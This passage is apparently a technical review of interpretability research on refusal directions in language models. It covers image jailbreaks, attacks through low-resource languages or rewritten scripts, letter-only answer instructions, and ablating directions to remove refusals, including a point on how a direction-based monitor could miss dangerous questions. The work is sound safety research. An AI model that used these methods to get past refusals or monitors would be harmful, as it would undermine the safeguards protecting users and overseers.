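Attack types differed greatly in how often they worked. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the median type succeeded on 10% of requests and the best on more than 60%. The classifiers could therefore have done well on familiar types just by recognising their style, as in the example with role-play and code. Style would not help with a new type and could even mislead, which would explain accuracy below chance. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, though they say that universal features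 may exist. The results fit their conclusion, but they would also fit a common cause that the classifiers missed because style was easier to learn.

Some results are also based on few successful jailbreaks. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, and the median attack worked on about six.

This failure to transfer is consistent with the steering results of Ball and colleagues, because steering with a vector and predicting with it are different tests. Subtracting $(-2, 8, 0)$ restores refusal in the code attack above because the vector's small refusal component is enough. The same vector is a poor predictor of which code attacks will succeed if style dominates its scores.

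Kirch and colleagues also used their classifiers to steer the models. The linear classifier supplied one fixed vector, which they added or subtracted at every token in the middle layer. For the neural networks, they changed each activation by gradient descent until the predicted outcome moved by a set amount. Steering with the simpler of the two networks changed compliance most in both directions, at settings that left MMLU accuracy roughly unchanged. They take this as evidence that models encode the relevant features non-linearly. The advantage over the linear classifier may come partly from adapting the change to each activation.

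Jailbreak detectors transfer more easily to new requests than to new attacks. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a prompt's framing from its goal in the activations and uses only the framing to detect jailbreaks. The detector's accuracy dropped little on goals absent from the calibration data, which makes sense because it only needs to recognise the framing to detect an attempt. It doesn't predict whether the attempt will work.

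Success directions also depend on reliable labels. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a language-model judge. A direction based on the phrase-matching labels would mostly separate replies with stock refusal phrases from replies without them. Labels also depend on chance. The paper sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, and for half of the requests the model judge rated at least one reply a success. An attempt labelled a failure might therefore have worked on another try.

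### Jailbreaks that use images

Adding an image to a prompt can weaken a vision-language model's refusal even when the text is openly harmful. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that adding a blank image raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one dataset.

Their method uses both kinds of comparison from the start of this section. They compute a success direction $\hat{d}$ by subtracting the average activation on refused harmful prompts from the average on harmful prompts that the model answered, and scaling the result to length 1. For each prompt, they also compute the shift that the image causes, which is the activation with the image minus the activation without it. The projection of the shift onto the success direction is the jailbreak-related shift:

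$$s = \big(x(\text{text} + \text{image}) - x(\text{text})\big) \cdot \hat{d}$$

In the toy example, the role-play shifts request 1 by $(-4, 8)$. The success direction is $(-1, 0)$, so $s = 4$, and the style part of the shift does not affect $s$.

Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole shift gives a cosine, which was usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign prompts. To check whether the direction depended on the data, Wei and colleagues computed it separately from three datasets with three kinds of image each. The nine versions had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7 at layer 19 of LLaVA. Fifty examples per class were enough for a stable estimate. In the middle and late layers, projections onto the direction separated jailbreaks from refusals with an AUROC above 0.85.

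This is far more stable than the transfer between text attacks, but the test is easier because every dataset adds an image to a harmful request, while the 35 text attacks change prompts in very different ways. The answered and refused prompts may also differ in topic, and similar topics could recur across datasets.

One of their experiments controlled for topic by pairing each request with five images. Images more closely related to the text caused larger jailbreak-related shifts and more jailbreaks. In another experiment, they added noise to the images, and both the shift and the jailbreak success rate fell as the harmful content became harder to see.

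Removing the jailbreak-related shift from LLaVA's activations lowered attack success on one dataset from 77.3% to 12.2%, with almost no loss on benign benchmarks. Pushing activations along the jailbreak direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the harmful prompts it had refused. A defence using a direction computed from openly harmful text also reduced the success of attacks in which the image alone conveyed the harmful intent, though less effectively in LLaVA (from 67.0% to 35.3%).

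Wei and colleagues conclude that these models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. Earlier researchers had argued that images keep the model from noticing the harm, but they relied largely on prompts that moved the harmful words from the text to the image, so the change in wording could have explained their results. When the text was openly harmful, the prompts that the models answered remained separate from benign ones in activation space, and many of the harmful replies included safety warnings. The warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may notice the harm only once it has begun to write, as in the text attacks that Chua and colleagues studied.

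### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that no single explanation covers all jailbreaks, since the same strategy may work for one kind of harm and fail for another. They look instead for the smallest set of changes that makes the model refuse one particular jailbroken prompt. Their method, LOCA, works as follows:

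1. Match each token of the jailbroken prompt to a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every sparse autoencoder latent, estimate the effect of copying the plain request's value along that latent's direction into the jailbroken run.
3. Make the change that should bring the probabilities for the first reply token closest to those of the refused request.
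4. Recompute the estimates and repeat until the model refuses.

The estimate multiplies a gradient by the size of the change. If $h_j$ and $h_o$ are the matched activations in the jailbroken and plain runs, and $v$ is the latent's direction, it is

$$\big(\nabla_{h_j}\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_o - h_j) \cdot v\big)$$

where $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the two sets of first-token probabilities. A negative value means that the change should make the jailbroken run behave more like the refused one.

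In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring refusal took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed to restore it after 20. Recomputing the estimates helps because one change can alter the effect of the next. A few interpretable changes can therefore restore refusal after a jailbreak, but the easiest way to do so may not reverse what the attack did.

In early layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and post-instruction tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms after the model has read the request.

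## Transfer across datasets, refusal types and languages

A direction that controls refusal of English requests from AdvBench might have no effect on requests in Thai, or on questions that a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Researchers test for transfer by computing a direction on one set of prompts and applying it to another. Their conclusions depend partly on what they measure.

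### Sources, targets and measures

Researchers usually report transfer experiments in a table. Each row is a source, the set of prompts they extracted the direction from, and each column is a target, the set they test it on. The diagonal, where source and target match, shows how well each direction works on its own source set. Every column also needs a baseline without intervention, because a model that already answers 90% of harmful requests in some language refuses too few for removing the direction to make much difference.

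The cells can hold any of these measures:

- the cosine between the source direction and the target's own direction
- the accuracy on the target of a classifier trained on the source
- the change in the model's behaviour on the target when researchers add or ablate the source direction

These can disagree even in a very simple model. Suppose refusal depends only on the projection onto a unit vector $\hat{r}$, a harmful prompt has the activation $a\hat{r}$, and the source direction $\hat{u}$ has a cosine of $c$ with $\hat{r}$. Then:

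$$\text{adding } k\hat{u} \text{ gives } a + kc, \qquad \text{ablating } \hat{u} \text{ gives } a(1 - c^2)$$

At a cosine of 0.7 between the two directions, addition has 70% of its full effect, but ablation removes only 49% of the projection. At 0.5, the figures are 50% and 25%. Increasing the steering strength can make up for a poor match, but ablation has no strength setting to increase. This fits the results for the 11 categories of refusal, whose directions mostly worked for steering but not for ablation.

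Classifiers can also fail when every score is lower on the target than on the source. A classifier may then rank the target prompts correctly but still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its threshold.

### How to read a cosine

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. For $d = 4{,}096$ this is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is about 32 times the size expected by chance.

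The highest cosine to expect between two directions is often below 1, because sampling noise makes even two halves of the same dataset give slightly different directions. The cosine between those halves is the ceiling for comparisons with any other direction. In Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues measured ceilings from 0.77 to 0.94, depending on which groups of prompts they contrasted. *RAS* (2026) compared directions from five prompt sets in a Llama model and found an average cosine of 0.94.

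If the noise in each estimate is at right angles to everything else, which is nearly true in high dimensions, then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{s_A\, s_B}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the split-half cosines of the two datasets.

In Gemma 2 9B, the direction that separates refused harmless requests from answered ones had a cosine of 0.10 with the standard refusal direction. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.017 in size. The split-half cosines of the two estimates are 0.77 and 0.92, which means noise limits the measured cosine to about 0.84. Dividing 0.10 by this ceiling gives 0.12. Averaging many estimates, which should remove the noise directly, also gave about 0.12, so correcting for noise barely changes the result.

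High cosines also need checking, because subtracting the same benign average from two unrelated sets can produce a cosine of 0.5, as with the 11 categories. Bosco and Srinivasan passed random directions through a map fitted between two models, and some came out with a cosine of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction, because the map was biased toward that direction.

### Fourteen languages

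The main study of transfer across languages is *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They translated the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 other languages and computed directions with the same method, except that they listed phrases that open refusals in each language. They then tested 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the replies back into English, and used a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether the model had refused.

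Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating any of the directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai brought compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. Adding the English, German or Thai direction lowered compliance to near zero in most languages.

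The main exception was Yoruba, in which the models answered 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts also worked poorly in other languages, although they worked better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, where the model already refuses reliably.

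The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, and their cosine similarity was highest near the layers they were extracted from. Some of this similarity may come from the data, because all the prompts are translations of the same English set. If the English direction also encodes topic or request style, the others probably do too.

### Why attacks in other languages still succeed

Translating a request can get it past refusal, even if the refusal directions are parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. In their plots, harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

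They quantify separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other. English did score highest in all three models. But among the other languages, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B run almost opposite to the explanation:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
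| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

Yoruba has the best separation outside English and by far the most compliance. The researchers attribute its score to unusually compact clusters. In Gemma, Yoruba has the lowest score, as their explanation predicts.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, a classifier could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful prompts projected less strongly onto the harmfulness direction taken from well-resourced languages. Adding a larger multiple of that direction could restore refusal.

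A threshold would explain both sets of results. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 4. In English, harmful prompts project to 7 and harmless ones to 2. In a low-resource language, harmful prompts project to 3.5 and harmless ones to 1. A classifier using the same direction, with its own threshold for each language, would tell them apart without error, but the model would refuse harmful prompts only in English. On this view, refusal depends more on the absolute size of the projection than on how well the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts.

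A model can also detect harm in every language without refusing equally in all of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. Its harm directions had cosine similarities of about 0.90 between English and Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. *Minionese* (2026) likewise distinguishes failing to detect harm from detecting it but failing to refuse, and treats both as causes of multilingual jailbreaks.

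### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
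|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The figures in the last two columns are high whatever the intervention, so Ivanova divides the change in compliance by the largest change possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

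A value of 1 means ablation removed all remaining refusals. The English direction scores about 0.8 on Bashkir and 0.9 on Tajik. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir because ablating it made the model refuse more often.

Ivanova concludes that directions transfer well from languages with full or partial safety alignment, but that Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, whose direction has a $\Delta$ of about 0.63 on Belarusian and 0.30 on English. The first figure is higher than the Belarusian direction's $\Delta$ on either Bashkir or Tajik. The scores in the Tajik column are also imprecise, because only 8 percentage points of refusal remain there and a 2-point error in compliance changes $\Delta$ by about 0.25.

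The choice of layer may also matter. The English direction came from layer 30, where its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01, but the two languages aligned best at layers 35 to 40. The study did not test whether a Bashkir direction from those layers would work better.

WildGuard's compliance rate counts every reply that is not a refusal, including replies based on a misreading of the question. A model may therefore comply with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir without understanding them.

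### Rewritten scripts

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) separates misunderstanding from compliance by rewriting requests without changing their meaning. It uses Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits), ITRANS (a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters) and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). Across ten models, the average refusal rate fell from 93% in Arabic to 25% in Arabizi. Most of the lost refusals became off-topic text, which made up 64% of Arabizi replies. Across all scripts, only 1% of 12,000 replies contained specific, usable harmful content.

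The models could often work out the meaning of a request when asked. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options in 78.5% of trials, where guessing would give 25%, but it refused only 5% of Arabizi requests. In another experiment, models first rewrote the request in its native script and then answered their own version. Refusal rates rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, including from 34% to 86% for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS.

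Bin Safi then took the rewritten requests that models did refuse and ablated the refusal direction from the native script. "Engaged" below means that the model either answered or refused the request, which is a rough measure of how well it reads the script:

| Model and script | Requests engaged | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 52% | 100% of 17 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 56% | 72% of 29 |
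| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 88% | 45% of 38 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Leetspeak | 90% | 29% of 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Leetspeak | 88% | 0% of 46 |

Random directions removed none of the refusals. Bin Safi infers that a model's few refusals in a script it reads poorly come from the native mechanism, while its refusals in a script it reads well depend on something the single direction does not capture.

The table fits that idea loosely, but script and reading level vary together. Gemma-3-27B engages with Arabizi as often as Llama-3.2-3B does with Leetspeak, yet ablation removed 45% of Gemma's refusals and none of Llama's. The Llama result is also hard to interpret because the English direction removed only 22% to 30% of refusals in ordinary English. The evidence is better for Gemma-2-9B, where the English direction removed 93.5% of English refusals and 25.5% of Leetspeak ones, as measured by phrase matching.

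For comparison, Bin Safi swapped directions between languages in their native scripts. These results show how poorly a cosine can predict the effect of an intervention:

| Model | Cosine, English and Arabic | English refusals removed by English / Arabic direction | Arabic refusals removed by Arabic / English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 26% / 71% | 78% / 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.96 | 2% / 49% | 60% / 17% |
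| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 90% / 84% | 87% / 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 30% / 51% | 42% / 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.52 | 75% / 90% | 98% / 59% |

Transfer was better in Gemma-3-1B, which had the lowest cosine, than in Gemma-3-4B, which had one of the highest. In four of the five models, the Arabic direction removed more English refusals than the English direction did. With 50 requests per language, noise cannot explain gaps as large as 26% against 71%. However, the rows are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the replies of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, while a cruder classifier based on wording judged the rest.

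### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests transfer between the two kinds of refusal with its 213 matched sets of prompts. One set consists of requests for phone numbers. The knowledge request is for the number of a character from an invented novel, and its control is for the Library of Congress's. The safety request is for a neighbour's number, and its control is for the building manager's.

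The study computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the controls. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of which had extra training in both kinds of refusal. The study also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them, and concludes that the shared part dominates. But this projection is just another way of writing the cosine:

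$$\text{projection} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

Classifiers gave a less symmetrical result. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50:

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals and controls | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals and controls | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

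The safety classifier performs almost as well on knowledge prompts as on safety prompts, but the knowledge classifier performs close to chance on safety prompts. The study's explanation is that a shared mechanism first determines that the model will refuse, and later computation specifies the grounds. Safety refusals would then rely mostly on the shared mechanism, and knowledge refusals would rely more on features specific to them.

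The same asymmetry could arise if knowledge refusals came with an extra signal that is easy to detect. Suppose an activation has one number for refusal and one for how unfamiliar a name is. Both kinds of refusal raise the first number by 4 on average, and knowledge refusals also raise the second by 3. The directions are $(4, 0)$ and $(4, 3)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Suppose also that the standard deviation between prompts is 2 for the refusal number and 0.5 for the name number.

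A linear discriminant classifier gives more weight to directions that vary little within each class. When trained on safety prompts, it can use only the refusal number and gets 84% right on both kinds of prompt. When trained on knowledge prompts, it relies mainly on the name number and gets almost all knowledge prompts right, but only about 50% of safety prompts. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the shared signal is equally strong in both kinds of refusal.

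Invented names are an obvious candidate for such a clue, because the knowledge questions are about things that don't exist and their controls are about well-known things. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models, with the extra training in reverse order, and in 125 matched sets based on XSTest. These results make it unlikely that the asymmetry is a quirk of one model or dataset, but they don't rule out the clue as an explanation if the new sets also pair invented things with real ones. Reporting how well each classifier ranks the prompts, as well as its accuracy, would show how much of the drop comes from a misplaced threshold.

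In the tuned Llama model, steering with either direction worked on both kinds of control prompt, so steering does not show the same clear asymmetry. The part of each direction not shared with the other mostly changed the stated reason for refusing, towards missing information in one case and safety in the other.

### Forcing a multiple-choice letter

Refusal can also fail to transfer between two formats of the same question in the same language. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and its accuracy on them was about the same whether or not it refused the open-ended version of the same question.

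The study then varied the prompt to test which part of the format mattered. For questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of a refusal opening was still about 0.5 when the prompt showed only the question and the answer options. Adding an instruction to reply with just a letter cut it to about 0.05, while describing the task as multiple choice left it at 0.34 to 0.52. The letter-only instruction, rather than the presence of options, therefore suppresses refusal.

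The timing suggests that choosing a letter might pre-empt refusal. In multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter rises sharply between layers 15 and 18 of Llama, and no refusal signal forms. In open-ended prompts, the probability of opening with a refusal builds gradually from about layer 11.

To test this, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from about 0.008 to 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. But 0.05 is still far below the 0.5 seen without the instruction, so these heads account for only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

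The multiple-choice questions were also about as far from the refusal direction as benign prompts were, so a monitor based on that direction could miss dangerous questions whenever the prompt specifies the answer format.

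## Transfer across models

The claim that a refusal direction transfers between models can mean any of these things:

1. The method transfers. Researchers run the same procedure from scratch on another model and find a direction that controls refusal there.
2. The vector transfers to a related model. A vector computed in a chat model, for example, works unchanged in the base model from which developers trained it.
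3. The vector transfers to an unrelated model. It works there after researchers fit a mapping between the two models' activations.

Arditi and colleagues' results on 13 models support only the claim that their method works across models. They computed a new vector for each model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors have anything in common.

The method also needs a model that has learned to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan tried it on Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that rarely refuses harmful requests. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the mean-difference direction did not cause refusals at any strength that left the text coherent.

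### Vectors moved between base and chat models

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a base model and its chat version have the same width and roughly the same coordinates. Researchers can copy a vector from one to the other without a mapping.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested transfer between base and chat models in three pairs. The base models refused more than most researchers had assumed. Given prompts in a user-and-assistant format, they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models, and both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's vector to the base model raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%, and ablating it removed nearly all refusals. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that these two base models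 already had.

The results differed for LLaMA 1 7B. Adding the vector from its chat version, Vicuna, still made the base model refuse, but ablation did not remove the base model's own refusals. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's vector removed refusals, but ablating the base model's vector did not. Steering with the base model's vector also tended to produce a different kind of refusal, in which the model said it did not understand the request or was not capable of it.

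The training data may explain the difference. LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and could have learned from ChatGPT refusals posted online. Commenters on the post added that Qwen's developers used their own models to generate training text for the next version, Qwen2, and that Gemma's developers filtered unsafe text out of the training data. Such models are not base models in the older sense of having learned only from ordinary web text. But leaked chat transcripts can't be the whole story. Pythia 12B, which learned from a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% when the prompt began with Vicuna's system prompt. (Many of those refusals were claims of not understanding.)

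Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The refusal direction from a fine-tuned model worked in the base model, but the one from the base model worked poorly in the fine-tuned model. A direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both models and transferred well. Fine-tuning therefore does not simply rearrange the whole activation space, since that would have disrupted the truthfulness direction too.

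Transfer can work from one model to another but not in reverse, as a simple example shows. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for harmful content. Harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ in both models, and both models refuse when the first number is at least 1. Harmful prompts average $(1, 4)$ in the base model, which recognises harm but barely refuses, and $(4, 4)$ in the chat model.

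| Activation | Direction ablated | Result | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, $(1, 4)$ | From the chat model, $(4, 4)$ | $(-1.5, 1.5)$ | Complies |
| Chat model, $(4, 4)$ | From the base model, $(1, 4)$ | $(2.8, -0.7)$ | Refuses |

The base model's vector mostly represents harmful content, so ablating it leaves most of the chat model's refusal signal in place. On this account, forward transfer fails because the base model seldom refuses, so contrasting harmful and harmless prompts captures little refusal.

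### When the direction appears in training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracks the refusal direction through the released checkpoints of an OLMo model. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its mean-difference vector had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, it refused nearly all the selected prompts and had a working refusal direction. The directions at later checkpoints, after training on preferences and then on automatically checked rewards, closely matched the final one.

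Ablating the refusal direction removed considerably fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than at the later checkpoints, even though the direction had hardly changed. Directions at two checkpoints can therefore have a high cosine similarity without controlling refusal equally well. The training stages also used different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a particular training method caused the change.

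This fits the low cosine similarity that Reblitz-Richardson measured between the refusal directions of OLMo-3's base and finished versions, but differs from what Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen and Gemma. Whether a base model already has a usable refusal direction seems to depend on the model, and probably on its pretraining data.

### Different training methods, different directions

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B base models to refuse in three ways:

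- supervised fine-tuning on example replies
- supervised fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe
- ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies

In all three model families, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity that fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers of Gemma. Training with written reasoning gave the direction least like the others.

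The study also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, as a fraction of the average activation norm. In Llama and Qwen, this distance peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose only gradually after training with reasoning. The study presents this as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal across the network. A simpler explanation is that a model trained with reasoning begins its reply by reasoning, so its activations at the end of the prompt don't yet have to determine whether it will refuse.

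The comparison does not isolate the training method as well as the study suggests. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The trained models also differed in how much they refused. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, attack success in Llama was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. Some of the difference in direction could come from the data or the strength of refusal.

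### Drift under further fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a chat model again for their own purposes, which can leave a previously computed direction out of date. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while training it on ten harmful examples, a deliberate stress test. They started from a concept cone for refusal in the original model, with $k$ perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $B_0$. Their alignment measure is the cosine between an activation $h$ and its projection onto the space these vectors span, which simplifies to

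$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|B_0^\top h\|}{\|h\|}$$

They also re-estimated the cone during training. If $B_t$ is the new basis, the drift is

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. With $k = 2$ and angles of 0 and 60 degrees, the drift is $1 - (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$. With $k = 1$, it is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the two directions.

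As training went on, alignment on harmful prompts fell, drift rose, and the model refused less. Attack success reached 69% to 75% on three benchmarks. The fall in alignment means that harmful prompts produced less of the original refusal signal. The drift is harder to interpret because a cone estimated in a model that seldom refuses may no longer represent refusal.

To test whether the geometry matters, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri added a penalty for changing activations within the original refusal subspace. With the penalty, attack success in Llama stayed at or below 2%, whereas the same kind of fine-tuning without it weakened refusal. This comparison is better evidence that disturbing the subspace weakens refusal than the parallel trends are. However, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 67% with the penalty, compared with 76% after standard fine-tuning on the same ten examples.

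### Fitting a map between unrelated models

Copying a vector between unrelated models usually makes no sense. The vector may have the wrong length, since activations have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Even when the lengths match, the residual stream has no privileged basis, and each model learns its own coordinates during training. Bosco and Srinivasan compared refusal directions from different models without a mapping and found a cosine of about 0.01.

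To fit a mapping, researchers run the same $n$ prompts through both models. They put the source model's activations in the columns of a matrix $X_s$ and the target model's in the same columns of $X_t$. They then look for the matrix $W$ that best predicts the target activations from the source activations:

$$W = \arg\min_W\; \|WX_s - X_t\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = X_tX_s^\top\big(X_sX_s^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

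The first term is the squared prediction error. The second term keeps the entries of $W$ small, which makes the solution unique even when there are fewer prompts than entries per activation. The mapped refusal direction is $Wr_s$.

Suppose the source model has two numbers per token and the target has three:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | $(4, 1)$ | $(1, 4, 2)$ |
| Harmless average | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0, 2)$ |
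| Mean difference | $(4, 0)$ | $(0, 4, 0)$ |

A matrix that turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, a, 2b)$ maps both averages correctly. It also maps the source's refusal direction, $(4, 0)$, to the target's refusal direction, $(0, 4, 0)$.

That success was guaranteed. If $W$ reproduces the target's two averages, then

$$Wr_s = W\mu_s - W\nu_s = \mu_t - \nu_t = r_t$$

whatever the two models have in common. A map fitted closely to harmful and harmless prompts will recover the target's own mean difference, because the target's activations on those prompts already contain it.

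Bosco and Srinivasan recognise that a flexible map can construct the target's direction. They therefore also fit an orthogonal map, which preserves lengths and angles:

$$R = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = X_tX_s^\top$$

They argue that this map cannot create a direction because it can only rotate. But a rotation can carry any one direction onto any other, so the map could align the two refusal directions and little else. They also had to rescale every entry of the activations before fitting, so the complete map is not a rigid rotation of the original space. Without the rescaling, the directions mapped from Llama and Mistral into Falcon-Mamba had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and ablating them barely changed the model's behaviour. With the rescaling, the cosine was 0.998.

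### Transfer between transformers and other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan tested the flexible map on three pairs of models, in both directions. Each pair joins a transformer (Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) with a state-space model (Falcon-Mamba or Falcon3-Mamba). The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the target model answered:

| Source and target | No ablation | Target's own direction | Mapped direction | Mapped random direction |
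|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

In all six cases, ablating the mapped direction had a much larger effect than ablating the random one. In the transformers, ablating the mapped direction also worked better than ablating the target model's own direction, and most of the extra answers were coherent.

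The orthogonal map gave similar results in Falcon-Mamba, where ablating the direction from Llama led to 44.0% attack success. But the mapped vector has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, so this mostly repeats the test with that direction. In RWKV-6, ablating the mapped direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%, but ablating a random direction also raised it to 32.3%. In the hybrid model Zamba2, the effect was large at the output of the state-space layers (93.3% attack success, against 22.8% for a random direction) and small at the attention output (16.7% against 8.9%).

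Adding a mapped direction worked well in Falcon-Mamba, where the directions from Llama and Mistral cut the success rate of a jailbreak from 97.0% to 28.5% and 29.5%, respectively. It helped little in the transformers, which Bosco and Srinivasan attribute to adding the vector in the residual stream instead of at the write site. But in their own control experiment, it made little difference where they added a vector.

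They also tested whether the mapping works on new kinds of harm. They left out one XSTest category at a time, fitted everything on the other seven, and applied the source model's classifier to the target's activations. In the hardest category, the mapped classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 and the target's own had 0.78. The two AUROCs rose and fell together across categories. This doesn't show whether the map had merely found the target's own direction, because a classifier along that direction would do worse on exactly the same categories. The researchers argue that such a map would not reflect which categories are hard for the target.

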